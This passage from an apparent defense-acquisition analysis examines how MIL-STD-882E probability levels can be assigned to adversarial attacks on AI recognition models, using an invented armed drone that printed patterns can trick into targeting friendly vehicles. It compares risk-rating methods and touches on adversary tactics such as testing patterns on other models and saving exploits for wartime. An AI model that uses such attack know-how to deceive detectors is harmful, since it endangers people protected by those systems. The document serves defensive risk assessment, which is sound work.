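Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, use invented examples to show how an attacker's choices can make a conventional estimate unreliable. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which may be too unlikely to succeed, and so chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. In another example, the attacker doesn't know what will work and chooses the attack the defender ranked most likely, so even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

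An enemy will rarely see a program's hazard tracking system, but Brown and Cox also give an example that doesn't depend on a leak. Both sides know that attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

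Conventional analysis predicts attack B and recommends concentrating protection on it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it would not, heavy protection against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while light protection against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). If the attacker cannot find this out, heavy protection against B saves more lives, 540,000 compared with 480,000. The probability of attack B could be 0.42, 0.6 or 1, depending only on what the attacker can learn.

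Attacks often transfer between models, so an enemy who wants to deceive a detector can often test a pattern on another model with few resources and take it into the field only if it looks promising.

The enemy's choice of moment can also distort the conditional success rate. Suppose a printed pattern fools a detector 90 percent of the time in sunshine and 10 percent of the time under cloud, and half of all days are sunny. A test team that averages over the weather will report a success rate of 50 percent. An enemy who uses the pattern on one sunny day in five, and never under cloud, attacks on 10 percent of days. Multiplying these two rates gives a 5 percent chance of a wrong output on a given day. The true figure is 9 percent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9), because the enemy attacks only when the pattern works well. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) lists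 the failure to adjust for such correlations among the limitations of formulas of this kind.

An enemy's ability to choose the moment makes mishap frequency less difficult to define when many attackers act separately. Insurers can price burglary cover, although burglars choose their houses, because the total of many separate decisions changes slowly. A program might treat an insurgency of small, poorly coordinated groups the same way, but not a national army that develops one deception and issues it to every unit. Even an army is limited by the materials, time and access needed to make and place adversarial patterns. Intelligence staff may therefore be able to estimate an upper limit on the attack rate, even if they cannot predict the rate itself.

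### Sudden changes

*Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008) reviewed the US department's computer model for assessing the risk from 28 biological agents. The review committee believed that all of the model's assumptions and parameter values would change after a first attack, so the earlier analysis would no longer apply. It advised the department to drop the part of the model that dealt with repeated attacks, which also contained mathematical errors.

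The risk from a residual weakness could change just as abruptly. Suppose a type of armed drone has flown 10,000 missions without a mishap caused by deception. If the mishap rate were constant, the team could be 95 percent confident that it was below about 3 in 10,000. The team might rate a fatal mishap as Remote, which makes the risk Serious. The enemy then finds a pattern that deceives the drone and uses it on one mission in twenty, and half of these attacks lead to a mishap. The frequency is now 1 in 40 missions, which is Probable, so the risk is High.

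The 10,000 quiet missions gave no warning of this. If the program kept a running average over all missions, they would keep the frequency below Occasional, the next level up, for about another 420 missions. By then the drones would have had about ten mishaps.

Statistical forecasts of conflict have the same problem. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a later reply to a critic, quotes an evaluation of a US military system for predicting international crises. The evaluator found that simple models based on the recent past and on facts such as population size and mountainous terrain could come close to the system's targets of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. A model that used only the recent past could score well on some events but would miss every new conflict and every end to an old one.

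MIL-STD-882E partly allows for sudden change, since it calls for a probability level "at a given point in time" and for a new acceptance if the risk proves higher. A team can therefore still give a rating, but sudden change limits how long the rating stays valid. The standard sets no expiry date for ratings, so an old one can stand until somebody notices the change. The mishap rate can also fall quickly, for instance if the program retrains the detector to resist the new pattern.

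### Peacetime records

In peacetime, a program will probably count no mishaps from deception, however vulnerable its detector is, because nobody is trying to deceive it. Engineers can estimate an engine's wartime failure rate by multiplying its failure rate in training by some factor to allow for harder use. Applying the same method to a peacetime count of zero would predict no mishaps from deception in war, whatever factor they chose. An enemy also has a reason to save its best deception for a war, since using it earlier would give the defender time to respond.

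Long development times also make mishap frequency harder to define. Braun and colleagues note that defense systems can take decades to develop, so the security situation in which a system operates may be very different from the one its designers assumed. The National Research Council similarly criticized the homeland-security model for basing its probabilities on past events, when terrorists plan ahead and keep adjusting their tactics to exploit any evident weakness.

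Even extensive records of real attacks can mislead. Brown and Cox give an invented example in which the defender knows only the totals for two types of attack, while the attackers also know whether elite or ordinary members carried out each attack.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
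| Total | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

In both groups of attackers, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A. The totals make A look four times as dangerous as B because elite attackers nearly always chose A. If the defender strengthened its protection against A and the attackers switched to B, the success rate in each group would roughly double. Records from a past war could mislead a weapon program in the same way if the enemy's best units had favored one kind of deception.

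Peacetime data are still useful for other parts of the estimate. Flights with no enemy present show how often the detector makes the same mistake on its own. Trials in which testers play the enemy can measure how often an attack succeeds when one is attempted.

### Fleets that share one model

Suppose that 100 vehicles each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a mishap on a given mission. Another 100 vehicles all run the same AI model, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance on a given mission that the enemy will use an exploit that causes a mishap in every one of them. Both fleets can expect 0.1 mishaps per mission, but the risks are very different because the second fleet's mishaps would all happen on the same mission.

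| | Independent faults | One shared exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mishaps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one mishap | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

Dividing mishaps by exposure gives both fleets the same frequency, 1 in 1,000 per vehicle, which is Occasional under MIL-STD-882E. The fleet with the shared model would usually have the better safety record, since it would lose no vehicles in 999 missions out of 1,000. The standard's fleet descriptions do not distinguish between the two cases, because phrases such as "will occur several times" refer to the number of mishaps and not whether they happen together. A footnote in the appendix adds only that a program should define the size of the fleet.

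A team can deal with this by rating the loss of the whole fleet as a separate mishap, like the mass drone crash discussed under severity. If each vehicle is uncrewed and worth $500,000, losing one is Marginal, and an Occasional probability makes it a Medium risk. Losing all 100 would cost $50 million, which is Catastrophic, and the same probability makes it a High risk.

Mechanical systems can also share a fault, such as a bad batch of bolts, but the bolts tend to fail at different times, so commanders can ground the fleet after the first few failures. An enemy can hold an exploit back until every vehicle is in action.

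Total loss is an extreme case, because a physical pattern has to come into each vehicle's view and may not work every time. Suppose instead that the chance of the enemy using an exploit is 1 in 500 and that it works on each vehicle half the time. The expected number of mishaps is still 0.1, and a successful attack would still destroy about 50 vehicles at once. Using a different model in half of the vehicles would help, but perhaps less than it seems, because attacks often transfer between models.

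### The dispute over attack probabilities

Risk analysts have debated these problems mostly in the context of terrorism, but part of the debate concerns risk matrices in general and would apply to MIL-STD-882E even without an adversary.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) lists 882C, an earlier revision of the standard, among the standards that encouraged organizations to adopt risk matrices. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 percent. Such a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate the smaller of two risks as worse.

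Both problems appear in the MIL-STD-882E matrix when it is used with the example numbers. The Remote level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so fatal mishaps with probabilities of 2 in a million and 900 in a million are both Serious risks. A $1 million loss with a probability of 0.001 is a Serious risk, while a $900,000 loss with a probability of 0.009 is only Medium, although its expected cost is about eight times higher ($8,100 against $1,000).

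*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox's results and reports growing support for them among scientists, engineers and managers. A review of 30 oil-industry papers, described in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, lists inconsistent risk acceptance among the known flaws of risk matrices.

Cox's harshest finding, that matrices can be "worse than useless", concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst mishaps are also the rarest. An enemy who prefers to strike when the stakes are high makes severe mishaps relatively more frequent, so this finding may not apply to deception. MIL-STD-882E also uses its matrix largely to decide which official must accept a risk, which requires less precision than ranking every pair of hazards. But a rating of "Serious" gives that official little information about how large the probability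 or consequences are. The National Research Council objected when the Department of Homeland Security published only relative risks, because managers need some sense of both.

The council mainly criticized the department for treating terrorists' decisions purely as random events, with probabilities supplied by experts. It argued that the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended models in which the attacker observes the defenses and then picks the most damaging option, and it advised against using the existing model for decisions until the department had corrected it. The council still considered probability theory suited to the task and would have had experts estimate the chances of genuinely random events.

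These criticisms are not fully independent of each other. Gerald Brown, who wrote the 2011 papers with Cox, helped develop one of the alternative models that the National Research Council proposed. He also co-wrote a commentary on the committee's findings, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the conventional approach in a 2010 article, which Brown and Cox quote and dispute. Ezell's group multiplied the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences, and called the expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They reasoned that every probability depends on what the estimator knows, whether it concerns terrorism or an earthquake. On this view, an attack probability is a legitimate summary of the defender's knowledge. The practical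 argument for this approach is that officials must decide anyway, and a rough estimate at least lets them compare options.

Ezell and a colleague replied to Brown and Cox's criticism in a letter, arguing that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cited research in which experts' probabilities for political events and conflicts were slightly less useful than random guesses.

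Brown and Cox have the better argument about what an attack probability means, but their counterexamples do not show how often a rough estimate would mislead a real program. The evidence on political forecasting also does not apply directly to a weapon program, because it is probably easier to predict whether an army that already has printed patterns will use them than whether a war will break out.

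Ezell's point about scale also has some merit. The National Research Council acknowledged that nobody yet knew how long its game-theory approach would take to compute on problems of realistic size. Modeling the enemy's choices also still requires expert judgment about what the enemy wants and is able to do. Braun and colleagues similarly think that the risk from the external threats defense systems are meant to counter is extremely hard to calculate and necessarily based on assumptions, but they still want developers to include it.

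The definition in MIL-STD-882E leaves room for judgment because it allows an "expected" number of mishaps as well as an actual one. Once a guess about the enemy is entered in the hazard tracking system, it can look like a measured failure rate. A program can make this mistake less likely by recording the attack rate separately from the share of attacks that succeed, along with the date of the estimate and the enemy it assumes.

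It could also record a range of probabilities, which is closer to what Brown and Cox recommend. They advise defenders to consider every attack probability consistent with what they know and to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. But the matrix takes only one probability level. If the plausible range for a fatal mishap runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40, it extends from Remote to Probable, and someone still has to choose whether to rate the risk Serious or High.

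## Ways to assign a likelihood, worked through on one case

MIL-STD-882E does not prescribe a method for choosing the probability level of a mishap that an enemy could cause, and the Department of Defense's AI office has not filled this gap. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of that office, adopts the standard's definition of risk and treats adversarial threats as an external cause of it, but leaves the choice of assessment technique to the developer. A team can therefore choose among several methods, which can give the same weakness very different ratings.

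### An invented drone

The case below and its numbers are invented. An armed drone searches for enemy vehicles near friendly troops. A recognition model labels the vehicles in view, and an operator must approve each target before the drone fires. The program office knows that a printed pattern on or beside a friendly vehicle can make the model label it as an enemy rocket launcher. Retraining has reduced this weakness but not removed it. A strike could kill the vehicle's crew, so the severity is Catastrophic.

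Assigning a likelihood requires a precise description of the event. The Department of Defense's *RIO Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) suggests an if–then statement that gives the event and its consequence and leaves out any remedy. The guide covers risks to a program's cost, schedule and performance, not safety, but this advice also works here. For the drone, the statement could be "If an enemy puts a pattern near a friendly vehicle, then the drone may fire on the vehicle and kill its crew."

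The exposure is one engagement, meaning one occasion on which the drone examines vehicles and may fire. For each engagement:

P(mishap) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × P(harm given success)

An attempt means an enemy deliberately puts a pattern in the drone's view. Success means the model labels a friendly vehicle as a target, so the second factor is the success rate given an attempt. Harm means the drone fires and kills someone.

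The last two factors come from trials. Testers placed patterns near vehicles 30 times, and the model mislabeled the vehicle 18 times, so the second factor, the attack's success rate, is 0.6. In exercises, operators approved half of the false targets. The team assumes that every strike would be fatal, so the third factor is 0.5. An attempted attack therefore has a 0.3 chance of killing someone.

### Estimating all three factors

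The most direct method is to estimate the attempt rate as well. Suppose intelligence staff expect an attempt in one engagement in 1,000:

0.001 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0003

This is Remote by the example numbers in the standard's appendix. The team records it as 1D, a risk assessment code made up of the severity category (1) and the probability level (D). 1D is a Serious risk in the matrix.

Then details of the weakness leak, and the intelligence staff raise their estimate to one engagement in five:

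0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06

The mishap is now Probable, which makes the code 1B and the risk High, although the drone has not changed. The team would need a new risk acceptance.

More trials would not make the rating much more reliable. With 18 successes in 30 trials, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.42 to 0.75. Before the leak, this puts the mishap probability between about 0.0002 and 0.0004, a range that falls entirely within Remote. The estimated attempt rate is a guess about the enemy and by far the weakest input, since one piece of news raised it by a factor of 200.

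The team can partly deal with this by working backwards from the thresholds between risk levels. A Catastrophic mishap is a High risk if its probability is at least 0.001. Since an attempt has a 0.3 chance of killing someone, the risk is High if the enemy makes an attempt in more than about one engagement in 300. It is Medium only if attempts occur in fewer than about one engagement in 300,000. An official may find it easier to judge whether an enemy would try this in more than one engagement in 300 than whether 0.001 is the right estimate.

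The likelihood also depends on the exposure chosen. If a drone carries out 200 engagements in its life, a mishap probability of 0.0003 per engagement gives a 5.8 percent chance of at least one mishap. This is Probable, so the risk would be High even without a leak. According to slides from NDIA, a defense-industry association, the numbers in the previous revision, 882D, applied to an individual item, not a fleet. The appendix to 882E has a single column of numbers beside descriptions for both an individual item and a fleet.

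The third factor assumes that operators will stop half of the false targets. If the drone program followed the rule on mitigation by human action that the U.S. Air Force (2026) set for the Arnold test center, it could not rate the mishap below Occasional, and the risk would be High before the leak as well.

### Assuming that the attack happens

A team can avoid guessing the attempt rate by setting it to 1:

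1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The likelihood is Frequent, so the risk assessment code is 1A and the risk is High. The method suits a weapon meant for use against a capable army. Every input comes from trials, a leak does not change the result, and the team can compare two designs without knowing the enemy's plans.

Assuming the attack also suits weaknesses that nobody can fully fix. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), reporting on a workshop of security, legal and government specialists in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, expected that developers who cannot fully repair an AI system may be more likely to keep it in use with known vulnerabilities and concentrate on mitigation. If the team assumes the attack, it can measure directly how much a mitigation helps.

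However, most of that help does not change the risk level in the 882E matrix. Suppose a second sensor cuts the attack's success rate from 0.6 to 0.06. The probability of a mishap falls from 0.3 to 0.03, but the risk is still High. To reduce it to Serious, the program would have to get the attack's success rate below 0.002, since half of the successes would be fatal. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,500 trials with no successful attacks, and few programs could afford to print and fly that many patterns.

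The method also ignores how hard an attack is to attempt. A weakness that an enemy can exploit with a sticker gets the same rating as one that requires a billboard beside a guarded vehicle, if both attacks work equally often once in place. If nearly every residual weakness in a weapon is rated High, the rating no longer helps senior officials see which ones deserve the most attention.

The 0.3 may not be a probability in the standard's sense, because the standard defines probability as the likelihood that a mishap will occur, not the likelihood that it will occur if someone attacks. But the appendix gives an open-ended list of exposures, so the team could define the exposure as engagements in which an enemy attempts deception. The 0.3 would then be the expected number of mishaps divided by a specified exposure, as the appendix requires. The team should write this definition next to the rating,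 because an official who sees only "Frequent" may conclude that the drone will regularly kill friendly troops.

### Rating the attacker

Cybersecurity staff often rate the attacker instead of estimating a frequency. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) provides scales from Very Low to Very High. An assessor rates the adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how closely the adversary focuses on a particular organization or mission), then uses these ratings to judge how likely the adversary is to start an attack. The assessor separately rates how likely an attack, once started, is to do harm. One table combines the two likelihoods, and another combines the result with the impact.

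For the drone, the team might start with a capable and hostile army that has shown no special interest in this system:

| Rating | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | High |
| Intent | High | High |
| Targeting | Moderate | High |
| Likelihood of an attempt | Low | High |
| Likelihood that an attempt does harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Overall likelihood | Low | Moderate |
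| Impact | High | High |
| Risk | Low | Moderate |

The impact is High because NIST's description of that level includes loss of life. The "Low" risk before the leak is lower than the 882E matrix allows for a Catastrophic mishap, which is at least a Medium risk unless the program has eliminated the hazard. If someone copied NIST's "Low" into the hazard tracking system, the decision would go to the program manager instead of a more senior official.

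The team could carry over only the overall likelihood and match NIST's five levels to probability levels A to E. Low would become Remote, making the risk Serious, and Moderate would become Occasional, making it High. Neither document supports this match. NIST explains that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence, experience and judgment, not statistical likelihoods. It gives yearly rates for accidents, such as more than 100 times a year for the top level, but only verbal descriptions for attacks. Those descriptions also concern whether an adversary will start an attack, while a frequency under 882E depends on how often attacks occur.

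Some of the scales fit the drone poorly. NIST's intent scale mainly describes adversaries who want to obtain information or gain a foothold in an organization's computer systems, and an attack with a printed pattern requires neither. NIST has no separate scale for physical access, although the enemy has to get the pattern close to a friendly vehicle. The team can record access under "predisposing conditions", circumstances that make harm more or less likely once an attack begins.

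An assessor may also stop too early. NIST asks the assessor to rate each attack's relevance, from Confirmed (the organization has already seen it) down to Possible (a somewhat credible source has described it). If the rating doesn't meet the organization's own criteria, the assessor leaves the rest of the row blank. The analysis could then leave out an enemy's best deception because the enemy has saved it for a war.

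The scales are most useful for explaining an attempt rate. An official cannot tell from "0.001" alone how the number was chosen, but can question a note saying that the enemy has the skill and the motive and has not yet studied the drone. Using the scales would be a program's choice, since NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems, which include weapons, only if the responsible officials approve. Kapusta and colleagues do list the guide and MIL-STD-882E among the publications that informed their framework.

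### Scores for software vulnerabilities

For ordinary software, security staff can often look up a score. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's properties to help staff decide what to fix first. Neither CVSS nor its exploitability component is a probability, but the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) provides one. According to CISOPlus' *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, it uses observed exploitation and other signals to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a published CVE flaw within the next 30 days.

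**CVSS.** Version 3.1 calculates exploitability by multiplying 8.22 by four factors: how the attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to take part. The maximum is about 3.9. Suppose the team decides that the attack on the drone is complex and needs no privileges or user action. The score is then 0.5 if the team classes the attack as physical and 2.2 if it classes it as a network attack. Neither class fits, because the enemy neither touches the drone nor connects to it. Even if the team could agree on a class, it would have no basis for converting the score into a probability level.

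**EPSS.** The drone's weakness would have no EPSS score because it would not be a published CVE. Suppose a similar service gave it a 5 percent chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, and the fleet carries out 400 engagements in that time. If exploitation means a single attempt, the average attempt rate is 0.05/400, or 0.000125 per engagement. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a mishap probability of about 0.00004, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If exploitation means that the enemy starts using the pattern in one engagement in five, the average attempt rate is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The mishap probability is then 0.003, which is Occasional, so the risk is High. The team cannot tell which result applies from the score alone, because the score gives the chance that exploitation begins but not how often it would happen afterwards.

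No public service comparable to EPSS appears to exist for military recognition models, and building one would be difficult. EPSS depends on records of real exploitation, but Musser and colleagues found in 2023 that most attacks on AI systems had taken place in research settings. They also describe several ways in which AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary software flaws:

- They arise from the interaction of training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training is complete.
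- Repair may require expensive retraining, or may not be possible at all.
- A vulnerability may exist in only some versions of a model, or disappear when the developer next updates it.
- People may disagree about what counts as an attack. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may or may not be trying to defeat it.

A scoring service for the drone would therefore have to specify which version of the model each score covers. It would also need a rule for when an odd paint scheme on a vehicle counts as an attempted attack. Musser and colleagues still thought that existing risk-management frameworks could accommodate AI vulnerabilities, with some adjustment.

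Better data on the likelihood of an attack may become available. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, but the catalog does not give the probability of an attack. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an article from the law firm Wiley, describes a proposal under which Department of Defense and contractor staff could report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including any exploitable weakness that could create safety risks. Such reports would give programs some evidence of which weaknesses people find and whether anyone uses them. They would not provide an attempt rate for the drone unless someone also counted the engagements without an attack, and they could easily miss attacks that nobody recognized.

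### Modeling the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set out in 2009, derives the probability of an attack from a model of the attacker's decision. The defender models what the attacker stands to gain and lose, assigns probabilities to the unknowns, and works out how often an attack would look worthwhile to the attacker. The method needs only the defender's beliefs about the attacker's payoffs, whereas standard game theory often assumes that both sides know each other's.

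Suppose the enemy values a fatal strike on a friendly vehicle at 100 points. An attempt costs either 20 or 40 points, including the risk of losing the team that places the pattern, and the defender considers the two costs equally likely. The defender also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy has tested the pattern and knows that an attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, meaning a fatal strike. Otherwise, the enemy assumes a chance of 0.1. The enemy's expected gain from an attempt, after costs, is:

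| What the enemy believes | Cost of 20 | Cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 chance of a fatal strike | −10 | −30 |
| 0.3 chance of a fatal strike | +10 | −10 |

An attempt is worthwhile only if the enemy has tested the pattern and the cost is low. If these conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Suppose also that the enemy can get a pattern near a friendly vehicle in only one engagement in ten. The attempt rate is then 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.015, and the probability of a mishap is 0.015 × 0.3, or 0.0045. This probability is Occasional, so the code is 1C and the risk is High.

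This method can capture deterrence. Suppose the program adds a sensor that cuts an attack's success rate from 0.6 to 0.2, so that an attempt has only a 0.1 chance of killing someone. If the enemy knows about the sensor, it would lose at least 10 points by making an attempt, so the model predicts no attempts. If the enemy doesn't know, attempts continue at the old rate and the probability of a mishap is 0.0015, which is still Occasional. If there is an even chance that the enemy knows, the probability is 0.00075, which is Remote, so the risk falls to Serious. The program might therefore reduce the risk by letting the enemy find out about the sensor, which an analysis with a fixed attempt rate would not show.

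Even if the model predicts no attempts, the team cannot record the mishap's probability as Eliminated. Under the standard, that level applies only when the hazard is no longer present, and the detector could still mistake a friendly vehicle for a target.

The model calculates the probability of an adversary's choice, as the National Research Council wanted, but its inputs are still guesses. If the enemy can get close to a friendly vehicle in only one engagement in 100 instead of one in ten, the original result falls from 0.0045 to 0.00045, and the risk falls from High to Serious. The model also assumes that the enemy weighs gains against losses, so it would miss a commander who attacks out of anger or to impress a superior even when the losses outweigh the gains. Its main advantage is that intelligence staff probably know more about an army's materials, access and aims than about how often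 it will try a trick that nobody has yet seen.

### Verbal levels and expert judgment

In peacetime, a program will normally have no representative data on how often a residual weakness leads to mishaps. MIL-STD-882E calls it "necessary and appropriate" to rely on its verbal descriptions in such cases, so this method has the clearest support in the mandatory text.

For the drone, the team mainly has to choose between Remote ("unlikely, but possible" in the life of an item) and Occasional ("likely to occur sometime" in that life). A team that knows of no real attacks will probably choose Remote, which makes the risk Serious, while one that imagines the drone in a long war may well choose Occasional, which makes the risk High. The descriptions don't specify whether the item's life includes a war.

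Asking several experts does not remove the problem. Suppose three people estimate the attempt rate:

| Expert | Attempt rate | Mishap probability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | 0.0005 | 0.00015 | Remote |
| Test engineer | 0.01 | 0.003 | Occasional |
| Former drone operator | 0.1 | 0.03 | Probable |

The median mishap probability is 0.003 (Occasional) and the mean is 0.011 (Probable). Both make the risk High. If the program had asked only the intelligence analyst, the risk would have been Serious. The standard has no rule for choosing experts or combining their answers. A sensible team would ask each expert for a separate estimate and the reasons for it before any discussion, and keep the individual answers in the record. Otherwise, an official would see only a one-word rating and not know that the experts had disagreed by a factor of 200.

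A manager who works with more than one scale could easily misread a rating, because the same probability can have a different label on each. In the Department of Defense's guide to program risk, the lowest of five levels is "Not Likely", which covers probabilities above 1 percent and up to 20 percent. After the leak, the drone's 6 percent would be Probable on the safety scale and Not Likely on the program scale. Before the leak, its 0.03 percent would be too low for the program scale. The difference is reasonable, because a 6 percent chance of a late delivery is much more tolerable than a 6 percent chance of killing a friendly crew in every engagement.

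### Tailoring and numerical definitions

The Department of Defense allows alternative probability levels, like alternative severity categories, only if they are formally approved and derived from the standard's own tables. This rule also applies when an official accepts the risk, so a program can't rate a hazard on one scale during development and then switch to an unapproved scale for acceptance.

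Tailored scales have precedent. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), a bulletin on whether aircraft are safe to fly, has an attachment with its own severity categories, probability levels and risk matrix. An older Air Force bulletin required an airworthiness matrix for setting risk levels and choosing who accepts the risk. The Arnold test center uses a local matrix instead of the one in 882E to determine which risks are High. A military department could presumably approve a scale for adversarial weaknesses in the same way. The scale could, for example, keep the six probability levels but define them for engagements in which an enemy attempts an attack, with thresholds that distinguish a 0.3 chance of harm from a 0.03 chance.

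The rule on numbers is looser, because the example numbers in the appendix are only guidance. The main text gives just one figure, that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. A program must document its own numerical definitions, but the standard does not expressly require separate approval for them if the verbal levels stay the same. On this reading, a program has some freedom to move the numerical boundaries between levels, though a department's own policy could overrule that reading.

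This freedom can change who signs for the risk. In the appendix, the boundary between Remote and Occasional is 0.001. If a program documented a boundary of 0.0001 instead, the drone's 0.0003 would become Occasional and the risk would rise to High. With a boundary of 0.01, the 0.0045 from the model of the attacker's choice would become Remote and the risk would fall to Serious. The appendix numbers don't rest on a scientific finding that would rule out such changes. According to the NDIA slides, a committee chose them, and the scale skips from one in a thousand to one in a million because there weren't enough levels for steps of ten. The one-in-a-million figure came from work on munitions, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'".

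None of the six methods is clearly forbidden, but they have different standing:

- **Three factors and the attacker's choice.** The appendix allows an "expected" number of mishaps, so a program can use either calculation. Neither produces the representative data that the main text prefers, because the attempt rate comes from judgment. The cautious course is to use the number to support a choice among the verbal descriptions.
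- **Assumed attack.** A program can use this if it documents attacked engagements as the exposure. If it instead presents 0.3 as the chance of a mishap in any engagement, the rating is wrong.
- **NIST's ratings.** These can inform a choice among the verbal levels. Replacing the levels or the matrix with NIST's would need approval, and might fail the requirement that alternatives derive from the standard's own tables.
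- **CVSS and EPSS.** The same applies to these scores, which can support a judgment about likelihood but cannot stand in for a probability level.
- **Verbal levels.** No tailoring is necessary.

A program that chooses its method after seeing the results can in effect choose who accepts the risk. It could prevent this by setting the method, the exposure and the numerical definitions in the safety approach it documents in step 1, before it has any test results. If it also keeps the attempt rate separate from the trial results in the hazard record, it can change that rate after a leak without repeating the trials.

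### Results for the drone

Under the department's rules, the component acquisition executive, who is the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency, accepts High risks. The portfolio acquisition executive, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks. This position is replacing that of program executive officer. The program manager accepts Medium and Low risks. In this example, every method that produces a risk level rates the risk Serious or High, so the program manager could not accept it alone.

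| Method | Mishap probability per engagement | Probability level | Risk level | Signing official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three factors, before the leak | 0.0003 | Remote | Serious | Portfolio acquisition executive |
| Three factors, after the leak | 0.06 | Probable | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Assumed attack | 0.3 (attacked engagements only) | Frequent | High | Component acquisition executive |
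| NIST ratings, before the leak | None | Remote, if the scales are matched | Serious | Portfolio acquisition executive |
| NIST ratings, after the leak | None | Occasional, if the scales are matched | High | Component acquisition executive |
| CVSS | None | None | None | Cannot be determined |
| Imagined EPSS-style score, one attempt a month | 0.00004 | Remote | Serious | Portfolio acquisition executive |
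| Imagined EPSS-style score, repeated attempts | 0.003 | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Attacker's choice, without the extra sensor | 0.0045 | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Verbal levels | None | Remote or Occasional | Serious or High | Either executive, depending on the level chosen |

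## The standard's separate rule for software, applied to learned models

Under MIL-STD-882E, an assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because past data cannot show how likely software is to fail. Programs must therefore make a second assessment that combines severity with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

This rule covers learned models because the standard defines software as computer instructions and computer data that enable a computer to perform its functions, and the weights a model acquires in training are computer data. The second assessment also has the practical advantage of not requiring an estimate of how often an enemy will attack, which was the weakest number in the drone example.

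### Control categories and the criticality index

The program first assigns each software function a control category.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no possibility for a control entity to detect a problem and step in |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent a mishap |
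| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions; redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
| 4, Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-significant information |

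The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which supplements 882E for autonomy and AI, uses "control entity" to mean either a human or software with authority to command the system.

A second matrix combines the category with severity to give the software criticality index.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
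|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing the program must do:

- **Index 1:** analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety-specific testing.
- **Index 2:** the same without the analysis of code.
- **Index 3:** the same without the analysis of design or code.
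- **Index 4:** safety-specific testing only.
- **Index 5:** no safety-specific work, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety.

This matrix looks like the risk matrix but does not measure risk. Index 1 means the software needs more scrutiny, not that the design is unacceptable.

### One recognition model in three uses

Suppose a program uses the drone's recognition model in three ways. In each, a wrong label could kill a friendly crew, so the severity is Catastrophic.

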